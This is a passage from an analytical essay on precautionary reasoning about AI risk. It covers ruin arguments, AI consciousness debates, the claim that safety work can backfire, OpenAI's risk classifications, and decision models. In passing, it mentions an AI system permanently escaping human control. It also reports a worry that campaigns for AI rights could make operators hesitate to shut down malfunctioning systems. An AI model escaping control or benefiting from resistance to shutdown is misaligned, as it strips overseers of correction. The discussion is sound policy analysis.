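Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Gardiner also thinks that disputes about precaution and climate change are over whether the rule's conditions hold (for example, over which outcomes are unacceptable) rather than over the rule itself.

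Suppose a developer is considering whether to withhold detailed help with virus reconstruction from anonymous users. Forecasters disagree widely about the chance of a large man-made outbreak, so estimates are unreliable. Most users would lose very little if the help were withheld. An epidemic would be unacceptable, and enough specialists think that models might contribute to one for the threat to count as realistic. The case for withholding the help seems good even without a reliable probability, although a working virologist might disagree that users would lose so little.

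A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify this way. The second condition fails for people who expect AI to cure diseases, because they care a great deal about the gains they would give up. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads this condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them, so someone who counts human extinction among those outcomes could still say that the condition holds. But the halt must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and it doesn't if a world without advanced AI remains exposed to another catastrophe that AI could have prevented.

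Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, objects that Gardiner's rule is redundant, because treating all the unknown outcomes as equally likely and maximizing expected value gives the same answers in Gardiner's cases and also works elsewhere. According to the encyclopedia, this method presents ignorance as if it were knowledge. With AI, the probabilities would also depend on how someone lists the outcomes. "Catastrophe" gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", but one third if someone splits the alternative into "prosperity" and "little change".

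### Taleb and colleagues on ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), limits precaution to actions with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment globally. It would forbid such an action until whoever proposes it shows with scientific near-certainty that it is safe. Everything else can go through ordinary risk management. The paper limits the principle this way to avoid what it calls "paranoia and paralysis".

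*The Precautionary Principle* (2014) focuses on "ruin" problems, which it defines as risks with a non-zero probability of unrecoverable loss. It gives the example of a gambler who loses an entire fortune. Unlike someone who loses half, this gambler has no money left to bet and so cannot win back the loss.

Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin, each of which looks reasonable, add up to certain ruin. A 1% annual chance of ruin comes to about 63% over a century and approaches 100% if the exposure never ends. However, this assumes that the exposure continues and that the risk does not shrink quickly. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the total would never reach 20%. The argument therefore applies less to a developer who releases one risky model and then learns how to make later ones much safer than to one who keeps taking the same risk.

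According to a summary of the work, the New England Complex Systems Institute's *Precautionary Principle* also rejects cost-benefit analysis for ruin problems because some outcomes may have infinite costs, which no benefit could outweigh. If the cost of a miss (M) is infinite, the threshold F/(F + M) falls to zero, so any credence in the hazard above zero is enough to act.

This argument implies too strict a standard. If ruin were infinitely bad, even near-certainty of safety would not be enough, because any remaining doubt would outweigh every benefit. The demand for near-certainty makes more sense if ruin is extremely but finitely bad, and then the size of M matters again. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also gives no guidance when both options carry some risk of it. For example, banning a technology that might end civilization could leave people defenceless against something else that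 might end it.

The argument is still useful for sorting AI risk claims. If AI companions deepen loneliness, the harm could be widespread, but a society can notice it and change course. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that permanently escaped human control, would be much closer to ruin. People can disagree about how to sort risks, though. Taleb and colleagues classify genetically modified organisms as a global risk but call the harm from nuclear energy "comparatively limited". Anyone who thinks that harm from modified crops would stay local will reject the first classification, and with it the demand for near-certainty.

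### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. The version he attacked in a 2005 book, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires regulation whenever there is "a possible risk to health, safety, or the environment", even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation carries possible risks too, so a rule that forbids anything risky forbids both the activity and the regulation.

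Sunstein thinks the weak form avoids this problem only by being trivial, because everybody already agrees that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. The encyclopedia cites many historical cases that cast doubt on this agreement, in which opponents of regulation used the lack of conclusive proof as an argument despite some evidence of harm.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to answer the charge of paralysis with a more elaborate principle. It starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Anyone applying it then specifies how bad the threat must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. Steel requires these to be in proportion to each other, which involves tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution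 it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test.

To find a suitable version of the precautionary principle, Steel would first set a safety target and then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose a government wants to prevent deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals and is considering restricting freely downloadable AI models. It might start with the rule that a scientifically plausible threat of such deaths is enough to justify restricting something. The rule would support restricting the models, since they could plausibly help attackers, but it would also count against the restriction, which could plausibly weaken the hospitals' defenders. The rule therefore fails the consistency test.

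The government could then raise the standard of evidence and require, for example, controlled tests or documented attacks. If only the danger from attackers meets that standard, the rule supports the restriction without contradiction. The efficiency test would then favour a less burdensome measure that meets the same target, perhaps early access for defenders. But if both dangers meet the standard equally well, the contradiction remains, and if neither does, the rule gives no guidance.

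The consistency test removes the paralysis when the evidence is lopsided, but when the evidence is balanced, it mainly shows that this version of the principle can't decide. Steel's defenders would say that balanced cases are rare. Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, replies to Sunstein that precautionary principles usually apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are usually unequal.

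Steel supports this by pointing out that continual delays in responding to early warnings have often led to serious and lasting harm. Such cases can't show how often early warnings are mistaken, so Steel also examined the standard examples of excessive precaution. Many of them had led to no regulation. In the rest, the regulation was mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, like the warning label the United States required on products containing the sweetener saccharin.

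This is good evidence that governments have tended to act too late on environmental and health hazards. It is weaker evidence about AI, because restricting a general-purpose technology can affect medicine, education and computer security at once, and would be much more expensive than requiring a label. Sunstein's position is more moderate than the objection suggests, since he accepts a limited precautionary principle.

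### When it is unclear which option is cautious

People can disagree about what caution requires even when they care about the same thing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would certainly do some harm to the land animals that drink from it. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will work, another that the lake will recover by itself, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does.

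The worst outcome, a dead lake and contaminated drinking water, can happen only if people add the iron, so Hansson concludes that the cautious choice is to leave the lake alone. But the largest avoidable loss comes from doing nothing when the treatment would have worked. Someone who mainly wants to avoid that loss will add the iron. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who also write on precaution, defend this way of choosing.

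The same ambiguity affects irreversible harm, which many people treat as the clearest case for precaution. Cutting down a rainforest closes off every other use of it, which seems a good reason to wait. But Chisholm and Clarke point out that inaction can also be irreversible, because the greenhouse gases people emit while they wait stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. With AI, publishing a model's weights is hard to undo, but delaying a medical tool can also do irreversible harm if it leads to deaths the tool would have prevented.

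The dispute over AI consciousness is harder still, because the two sides want to protect different beings. They disagree about whether some AI system is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland (2026) describes the dilemma in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. If people wrongly assume AI systems feel nothing, they could cause "suffering on an industrial scale". If they wrongly assume AI systems feel something, they waste resources that could have helped beings who do, and may lose some of the benefits of AI.

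The philosopher Jonathan Birch and a report led by Robert Long and Jeff Sebo argue for erring on the side of protecting AI systems. McClelland summarizes this approach as taking proportionate and relatively cheap precautions once a system has a significant probability of sentience. Birch gives no number for that threshold, but describes it as a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore".

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, also appeal to precaution, but to protect people. Their principle of "risk prudence" gives priority to reducing risks to human society. They worry that operators might hesitate to shut down a malfunctioning system in an emergency because a campaign had called shutdowns a violation of AI rights, and that companies might escape liability by shifting responsibility onto a supposedly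 conscious machine. They therefore presume that AI systems are not conscious until scientists predominantly agree that one is and a formal legal process has followed.

Zhou and colleagues agree with the other side that AI consciousness is deeply uncertain, but they reach a different conclusion because they start from what they call human-centralism, the view that human interests come first when they conflict with those of AI. Under this view, even a conscious system would not automatically get the rights of an animal, and people would by default be allowed to switch it off.

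Precaution can't settle this disagreement, since each side has already decided whose harm is most important to avoid. Zhou and colleagues are also wrong to think that their presumption follows from their starting points. Someone can put humans first in every conflict and still think there is a 10% chance that a system is conscious. That person would have a reason to protect the system whenever doing so required no sacrifice from people.

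In practice, the two sides may disagree less than their principles suggest. The harms that Zhou and colleagues describe come from legal personhood, heavy regulation and reluctance to shut systems down, while the precautionary principle that McClelland describes calls only for measures that require little sacrifice. A developer could avoid training a model on simulated torture without making it harder to switch off. Zhou and colleagues might still object, because they think protective measures can encourage the public to see AI as conscious.

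### Can anyone tell when the threshold has been reached?

McClelland thinks the precautionary principle fails here for a different reason. People turn to it because they are deeply uncertain, but applying it requires them to judge whether a system's probability of sentience is above the threshold. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign deserves, and whether signs that work for animals apply to machines. Some think only living things can be conscious. Any estimate will therefore have a large margin of error, and if that margin includes the threshold, nobody can confidently say whether the precautions should begin.

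The objection is strong against a principle with a single threshold, but weaker against one that adjusts the threshold to each measure's cost. Suppose credible probability estimates for some system range from 0.5% to 20%. If an expensive protection is worthwhile only above 5%, people within that range will disagree about whether to adopt it. If a very cheap one is worthwhile above 0.1%, they should all accept it. People who put the probability at practically zero would still refuse, so McClelland's problem remains, but mainly for expensive measures.

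One alternative is to avoid creating any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland argues that this approach fails too, because people disagree even about which cases are uncertain. For example, some people confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, while others don't.

McClelland proposes asking instead about "valence", the positive or negative quality of a mental state. Sharks have no colour vision, so a biologist can know that they don't experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, if an AI has no states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland recommends that developers avoid building systems with such states, and expects ordinary research to make these states easier to identify.

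This policy replaces a question that may never be answered with one that might be. It could also restrict AI development far more than McClelland suggests. McClelland cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who argue that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", which they distinguish from felt ones. If states like these counted as valenced, the policy would rule out a type of system that already exists. McClelland leaves open whether current models have valenced states and puts the burden of proof on critics to show that progress in AI requires them, which is again a choice about which error to risk.

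### The argument that safety work backfires

People in the examples so far agreed that making AI safer would be cautious, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall. She asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

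Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it while the technology keeps improving.
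4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the conclusion that people should not provide certain safety measures. They don't extend this conclusion to safety measures in general. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

Optimists expect AI safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety needs very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. Using AI to improve safety might keep safety and danger in balance on average, but a temporary lapse would be enough for a disaster.

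A second reply is mitigation, or limiting the damage when the failure comes, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff would both help the climber get higher and give her something to grab to slow her fall. She might then fall from a greater height and be hurt less, so the link between height and harm in the second premise is no longer clear.

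The third group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, accept that safety may make the *first* failure worse but want to count everything else that happens. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but people should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the third premise, although it seems to be a counterexample to the second, since the world is better even though the first disaster is worse. They reply that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. A small early failure might prompt reforms that prevent a larger one, and a good safety record might attract money that brings the final catastrophe closer.

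The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that failure is certain even with safety work. Suppose that AI without safety work will certainly fail and do 100 units of harm, and that safety work triples the harm of a failure but reduces its probability to q. The expected harm is then 300q, which is less than 100 whenever q is below one third. Safety work does triple the harm if failure remains certain (q = 1), but the argument doesn't hold if safety work has a reasonable chance of preventing the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that safety can become nearly perfect, but these don't establish that failure is certain. That would also require the risk to persist for long enough without shrinking quickly, as in the arithmetic of ruin.

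The third premise is more plausible for some kinds of safety work than for others. A filter that lets a company release a model it would otherwise have withheld is rather like chalk, but a test that leads a company to cancel a model is not, nor is a limit on how powerful models may become. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. The argument is therefore best read as a warning to check what a safety measure enables, not as a general reason to stop making AI safer.

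### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI applies a form of precaution through its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks. The framework has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes and needs safeguards even during development.

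In July 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a restricted release.

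These decisions are closer to Rio than to Wingspread. OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for proof of the hazard, but it also released the models without first showing that they were harmless. It was still more cautious than the Rio wording requires, because it added the safeguards when it simply could not rule a capability out.

OpenAI later concluded that the suspicion about Astra was right, but one such case can't show how often precautionary classifications are false alarms. Nobody knows whether the biological classification of July 2025 was one, because the laboratory trial was inconclusive. If it was, the people harmed were mostly those whose legitimate questions the safeguards blocked.

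OpenAI sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so it judges whether it has met its own burden of proof. The Wingspread participants wanted the people who might be harmed to take part in such decisions.

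## Stating the values and weighing them

Precautionary rules usually leave out how much worse one error is than the other. A company that restricts a model because it can't rule out a danger has presumably decided that missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm, but outsiders can't tell whether it considers a miss twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Explicit value weighing means writing this judgement down, in numbers or ranges, and deriving the decision from it. The consequences of each error remain just as uncertain, but people can see whether that uncertainty changes the decision and which assumptions are worth arguing about.

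### From a named action to a decision

Suppose a developer is considering identity checks for users who want detailed help with virology. It should first write down that specific action because, as Kaivanto argues, whether precaution is warranted depends on which precaution is meant. If the precaution proves unnecessary, identity checks will have taken some time and privacy from legitimate users, while withdrawing the model will have taken it away from everyone.

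The next step is to state the harm each error would do, including any harm from the precaution itself. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times as much, which slows the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. These harms follow from the phase-out whether or not CFCs destroy ozone, so they count against acting in both cases. Identity checks could also do harm if they drove users to models with no safeguards.

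An irreversible mistake has an extra cost when better evidence is on its way. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights now can't use that evidence later to decide whether to publish. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value", and Kaivanto adds it to the cost of a miss.

Someone also has to state whose interests count. The checks inconvenience the developer's customers, while an epidemic would kill people who have never used a chatbot.

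The developer can then put in figures. The figures below are only illustrative, and one unit equals the best guess at the cost of the checks.

| Assumption | Best guess | Plausible range | The decision reverses if it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the hazard is real | 5% | 3% to 10% | below 2% |
| Harm if the hazard is real and nobody acts | 100 | 20 to 400 | below 40 |
| Share of the harm that the checks prevent | 50% | 30% to 70% | below 20% |
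| Cost of the checks | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | above 2.5 |

With the best guesses, the checks prevent 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of expected harm at a cost of 1, so the developer should introduce them. Only the range for the size of the harm includes its reversal point, so more research on it would be most useful. Changing one assumption at a time can give too much confidence, though. With a 3% probability and 30% prevention, both within their ranges, the benefit falls to 0.9 and the decision reverses.

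The answer also depends on whose harm the second row includes. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an epidemic harmed every country in proportion to its population, an American agency that counted only Americans would put the harm at 4 instead of 100 and reject the checks.

### A signal detection model

The identity-check example takes the probability of the hazard as given. Kaivanto's model also includes the study meant to reveal the hazard, and gives the study result at which a regulator should step in. The model comes from signal detection theory, which deals with telling a real signal from noise.

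The model starts with two hypotheses, that an AI system is harmless and that it is harmful. A study gives the system a score, but studies are noisy, so a harmless system won't always get the same score. Kaivanto assumes that a harmless system's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmful system's scores follow the same curve, shifted to the right by a distance d′, called the discriminability.

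When d′ is 1, the two curves overlap a lot. Given a harmful system and a harmless one, the study would score the harmful one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The laboratory trial of 153 novices was only a little better. Its 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds corresponds to a d′ of very roughly 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the exact test.

The calculation also needs the base rate p, which is the share of such systems that are harmful, and the costs of the two errors, F for a false alarm and M for a miss, as in the simple threshold formula. The regulator should act if the score is above the cutoff

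x* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. This cutoff gives the lowest expected cost of errors. If both errors are equally costly and half of all systems are harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. A higher base rate or a costlier miss moves it to the left, so that weaker evidence is enough.

Suppose d′ is 1, 5% of systems are harmful, and a false alarm costs 1. The formula becomes x* = 0.5 + ln(19/M).

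| Cost of a miss (M) | Cutoff | Share of harmless systems restricted | Share of harmful systems restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 50 | −0.5 | 68.0% | 93% |
| 500 | −2.8 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be harmful. If the regulator gives a miss a weight of 5, it restricts 10 harmful systems and 32 harmless ones. At a weight of 50, it restricts 46 harmful systems and 646 harmless ones. At 500, it restricts all 50 harmful systems and about 947 of the 950 harmless ones.

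In the middle row, the cutoff is below the average score of a harmless system. A score of −0.5 is about 2.6 times as likely to come from a harmless system as from a harmful one, but it lowers the probability of harm only from 5% to about 2%. That is just high enough that the regulator should still act when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

Many scientists fix the false-alarm rate at 5% whatever the stakes. In this example, that is the best choice only if a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm. At 5%, the regulator misses about three quarters of the harmful systems. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss from errors is then 1.90 per system, compared with 0.82 at the best cutoff. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between scientists' conventions and the needs of policy.

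The base rate, p, affects the cutoff as much as the costs of being wrong do. Lowering p from 5% to 0.5% moves the cutoff about as far as lowering M from 50 to 5. A factory can estimate its base rate of defects from past records, but nobody has records of 1,000 comparable AI systems. For AI, p is somebody's credence before the study, and people disagree about that too.

### Red, amber and green

When a miss carries a loss of 500, the regulator will act on nearly any result, so the study is almost pointless. Kaivanto calls this a red light and thinks the regulator should intervene without waiting for better evidence. At a green light, hardly any result would justify intervention, so the innovation can go ahead. Amber covers the cases in between, where the result could change the decision. Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring in those cases.

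Someone has to set the borders between red, amber and green by deciding how close to certainty is close enough. Kaivanto plots the share of harmless systems restricted against the share of harmful systems restricted. A cutoff is red if its point lies within a small distance of the corner where both shares are 100%, and green if it lies within the same distance of the corner where both are zero. Kaivanto uses a distance of 0.004 as an illustration. Red then begins at a miss cost of about 444, so 500 is red, while 5 and 50 are amber. Green applies only below about 0.8, where a miss would be less bad than a false alarm. With a distance of 0.001, red would begin at about 688 instead.

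Amber is less reassuring than it sounds, because waiting leaves the system unrestricted. When a miss is given a weight of 50, even an average score for a harmless system is enough to warrant action. Waiting is safer if few people are exposed in the meantime. Regulatory sandboxes apply this idea by letting companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, on a limited scale and for a limited time, usually six months. The limits reduce the harm from a miss while everyone learns more. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices in 2024.

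If d′ is zero, the two curves coincide and no result favours either hypothesis. The amber region disappears, and only the simple threshold matters. With a base rate of 5%, the border between green and red is a miss cost of 19, so 5 is green, and 50 and 500 are red. Very poor evidence has almost the same effect. At a d′ of 0.1, amber covers only miss costs from about 14 to 25.

Kaivanto uses this to explain polarization. People who no longer trust scientists treat every study as if its d′ were zero. They have no reason to wait for evidence, so some will want to shut down AI development and others to lift every restriction, depending on how harmful they think each mistake would be.

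Better evidence can partly make up for disagreement about costs. At a d′ of 3, raising the cost of a miss from 5 to 500 increases the false-alarm rate from about 3% to 34%, whereas with weaker evidence it rises to nearly 100%. The regulator still catches at least 85% of the harmful systems across that range of costs.

### General-purpose models

Kaivanto doubts that anyone can apply the method to general-purpose AI such as large language models. To list the costs of error, a regulator needs to know what people will do with the product. A device that reads X-rays has one main use, but a general-purpose model has open-ended uses. Users may misuse it through carelessness or malice, or combine it with other AI tools in ways that are hard to foresee. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can credibly identify the costs of error, and that sandboxes suit particular applications of these models but not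 the models themselves.

This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to release a model at all. It matters less for narrow measures such as identity checks for virology, where the developer can at least describe the users who bear most of the burden. Kaivanto also demands more than some decisions need, because a regulator doesn't need a single correct value of M if every plausible value leads to the same choice. But the range of plausible values depends on which uses were considered, and a use that nobody thought of could put M far outside it.

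### Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risks

Governments already weigh costs explicitly when they regulate more ordinary hazards. US federal agencies use the guidance in Circular A-4 to estimate the benefits and costs of proposed regulations. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed amending the circular to cover threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. In public regulatory assessments at the time, no one had tried to calculate the value of preventing bioterrorism or of regulating hostile general AI.

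Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle because officials need to know which measures to take as well as whether to act. They have limited money and several competing proposals, none of which removes the risk entirely. Officials could apply the precautionary principle only to threats above some level of plausibility, but choosing that level would also require numbers. Phillips-Robins thinks they might as well use those numbers to compare the options.

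The method has trouble with catastrophes, as Phillips-Robins acknowledges. Some quantities, such as human height, rarely stray far from the average, but others have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If monthly changes in American share prices followed a bell curve, the largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 would have been around 16%, but it was actually 50.3%. Pandemics also have fat tails, and the deadliest kill far more people than the others.

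The economist Martin Weitzman has argued that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite if its probability falls slowly enough as its severity increases. This implies that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Human extinction limits the possible loss, but how much to spend then depends heavily on how bad the analyst thinks extinction is.

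Even without fat tails, a tiny probability of an enormous harm can outweigh everything else. The legal scholar Richard Posner gives $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of extinction. On that estimate, a $1 billion programme is worth funding if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 600,000, but it would be very hard to tell such a programme from one that achieves nothing. Phillips-Robins answers that the more uncertain an estimate is, the more people should rely on what they already know about similar programmes. Phillips-Robins would also require agencies to make a plausible case in words whenever their calculation relied on tiny probabilities of huge effects. This is a sensible check, but it leaves open what to do when the written case and the calculation support different decisions.

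Shulman and Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, argue that many measures to prevent catastrophes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, given plausible estimates of the risks and the costs of reducing them. They don't want governments to base the case on the value of future generations, because that could justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. However, their case is weaker for small countries, because a government with a fifth as many citizens as another would count only about a fifth of the benefit for the same expense.

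### What became of the 2023 revision

Phillips-Robins's proposal predates the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4, which did not include it. The April 2023 draft did have a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote but wanted the circular to clearly include catastrophic threats, even very improbable ones. They also asked for more guidance on irreversible outcomes, and noted that releasing an AI model's weights may be one.

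The final version came out in November 2023. In January 2025 the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) required the federal budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the office did so in February. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft, maintains that research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update. No new revision seems to have followed, so the 2003 version appears to still be in force.

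### Do invented numbers give false precision?

An analyst's guesses can look like measurements once they are in a table. The estimate that the identity checks prevent 2.5 units of expected harm looks exact, but every number used to calculate it was a guess.

Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers can't avoid guessing. People can refuse a bet, but an official who does nothing about a hazard has in effect bet that the drawbacks of acting would outweigh the benefits. The essay calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking, because every choice implies a probability.

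In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik makes a more modest case for using rough probabilities. Suppose preliminary studies suggest that one pesticide has a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and another a 0.4 chance. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, but assuming the worst about both would be even more arbitrary, and would lead regulators to spend as much effort on the second pesticide as on the first.

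Tomasik's reply is better, because a choice reveals very little about probabilities. A developer who rejects the identity checks may think that a terrible epidemic is very improbable, or that a fairly probable one would be mild, or may not have thought about either. Having to choose doesn't give anyone a probability worth writing down. Still, leaving the numbers out doesn't make the choice more accurate. Giving ranges and reversal points removes much of the false precision, as long as people who quote the result include them.

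### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people have what psychologists call protected values, things they won't put a price on. Kaivanto describes someone who regards the life of ecosystems as sacred and believes no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. In debates about AI, someone might likewise believe that no economic gain could justify creating a machine that can suffer.

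Protected values conflict with a standard assumption of decision theory, the continuity axiom. According to this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, is exactly as good to them as B. Suppose B is the world as it is, A is the same world with a new cure for a disease, and C is a world that has lost a species. Someone who holds the species' survival as a protected value refuses any gamble with a chance of C, however small.

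In the signal detection model, refusing to trade off a protected value amounts to assigning an infinite cost, which settles the decision regardless of the evidence, as in the argument about ruin. Kaivanto finds protected values in stronger versions of both the precautionary principle and the "innovation principle", which a European industry group has advocated since 2013. The weak innovation principle only requires regulators to count the innovation that a restriction would prevent, which they can do while following the weak precautionary principle. The stronger versions of the two principles can't be reconciled in this way because neither allows trade-offs.

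Kaivanto insists on finite costs because an axiom of normative decision theory requires them, but this won't persuade anyone who rejects the axiom. A more convincing argument is that almost every option, including doing nothing, carries a tiny chance of the outcome that a protected value forbids. Even people who hold such values have to decide which chances are small enough to ignore, and so accept a limited trade. If they still refuse to assign a finite cost, they can state the value as a limit on which options are acceptable and weigh only the options within it. Others can then see that the decision rested on this refusal rather than on an estimate of costs.

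### Who sets the costs?

In the worked example, increasing the cost of a miss, M, from 5 to 500 raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to almost 100%. Anyone who controls M can therefore largely control the result without changing the evidence. Kaivanto admits that opposing interest groups contest the costs, the assumptions about the evidence and even the tolerance that separates red from amber.

The history of Circular A-4 shows how much depends on these choices. Febrizio and colleagues report that the 2023 version instructed agencies to count effects on foreigners abroad in some cases, and suggested giving more weight to the gains and losses of poorer people. Under its recommended weights, a dollar to one person counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to someone with twice the income.

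The 2023 version also set a default discount rate of 2% a year for future effects. At a constant 2%, a harm 100 years away counts for about 14% of its size. Winter and colleagues wanted a rate of zero for irreversible harms, which would count them in full. Any of these choices could reverse a decision about a distant catastrophe. One executive order later undid the whole 2023 version. The underlying dispute between economic efficiency and a broader measure of welfare began long before the revision, and Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, expects it to continue.

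Defenders of explicit weighing can reply that an agency always acts on some view of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that leaving this view unstated makes it harder for critics to challenge. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who has written that having to give reasons can improve decisions and make officials more accountable.

But publishing the costs doesn't give critics the power to change them. A developer could publish a table that assigns a high cost to blocking users and a low cost to epidemics, and then release the model without the checks. A stricter formula can't remove this discretion either, because both versions of the circular say that good analysis requires professional judgement and can't follow a formula (Robinson, 2024).

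An outside body could set the ranges before anyone knows which decision they will produce. Developers could also publish their own decision alongside the one that follows from their critics' costs. Similarly, under the 2023 circular, agencies that gave extra weight to poorer people also had to present the conventional estimate, so readers could check whether the weights had changed the answer.

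## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Publishing the costs of each error doesn't settle much if people also disagree about how likely the hazard is. In the identity-check example, a critic could accept every cost in the table and still reject the checks because they put the probability of the hazard at 1% instead of 5%. Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing a policy without probabilities, and policy analysts have developed methods for finding policies that do acceptably well in many possible futures. Both let people act before they agree on probabilities, but part of their disagreement then shifts to which futures to consider.

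### Four rules and one table

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and doesn't know how dangerous it is. It can release the model to everyone (proceed), release it to a few vetted users and widen access gradually (staged release), or withhold it and stop work on its successor (halt). The losses below are invented, and the last three columns follow from them.

| Policy | Hazard absent | Hazard moderate | Hazard severe | Worst loss | Largest regret | Average loss |
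| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 40.0 |
| Staged release | 2 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10.7 |

Maximin, which Gardiner defends for a limited set of cases, compares only the worst outcomes. A developer who follows it will halt, because halting never loses more than 12 units. Compared with staged release, halting loses 6 fewer units if the hazard is severe, but 2 more if it is moderate and 8 more if it is absent.

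Minimax regret accounts for such missed opportunities. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future. If the hazard is severe, halting is best, with a loss of 12, so staged release has a regret of 18 − 12 = 6. If the hazard is absent, proceeding loses nothing, so halting has a regret of 10. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged release.

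Equal weighting treats every listed future as equally likely and compares the averages. It also leads to staged release, though only narrowly.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The Hurwicz rule scores each policy by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes,

score = α × worst loss + (1 − α) × best loss,

and the lowest score wins. When α is 1, this is the same as maximin. Staged release scores 2 + 16α and halting scores 10 + 2α, so staged release is better until α reaches about 0.57. Proceeding wins only if α is below about 0.02. The rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst, and no evidence about the hazard can tell anyone what α should be, since it describes the decision maker's attitude.

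### Adding a future in which halting backfires

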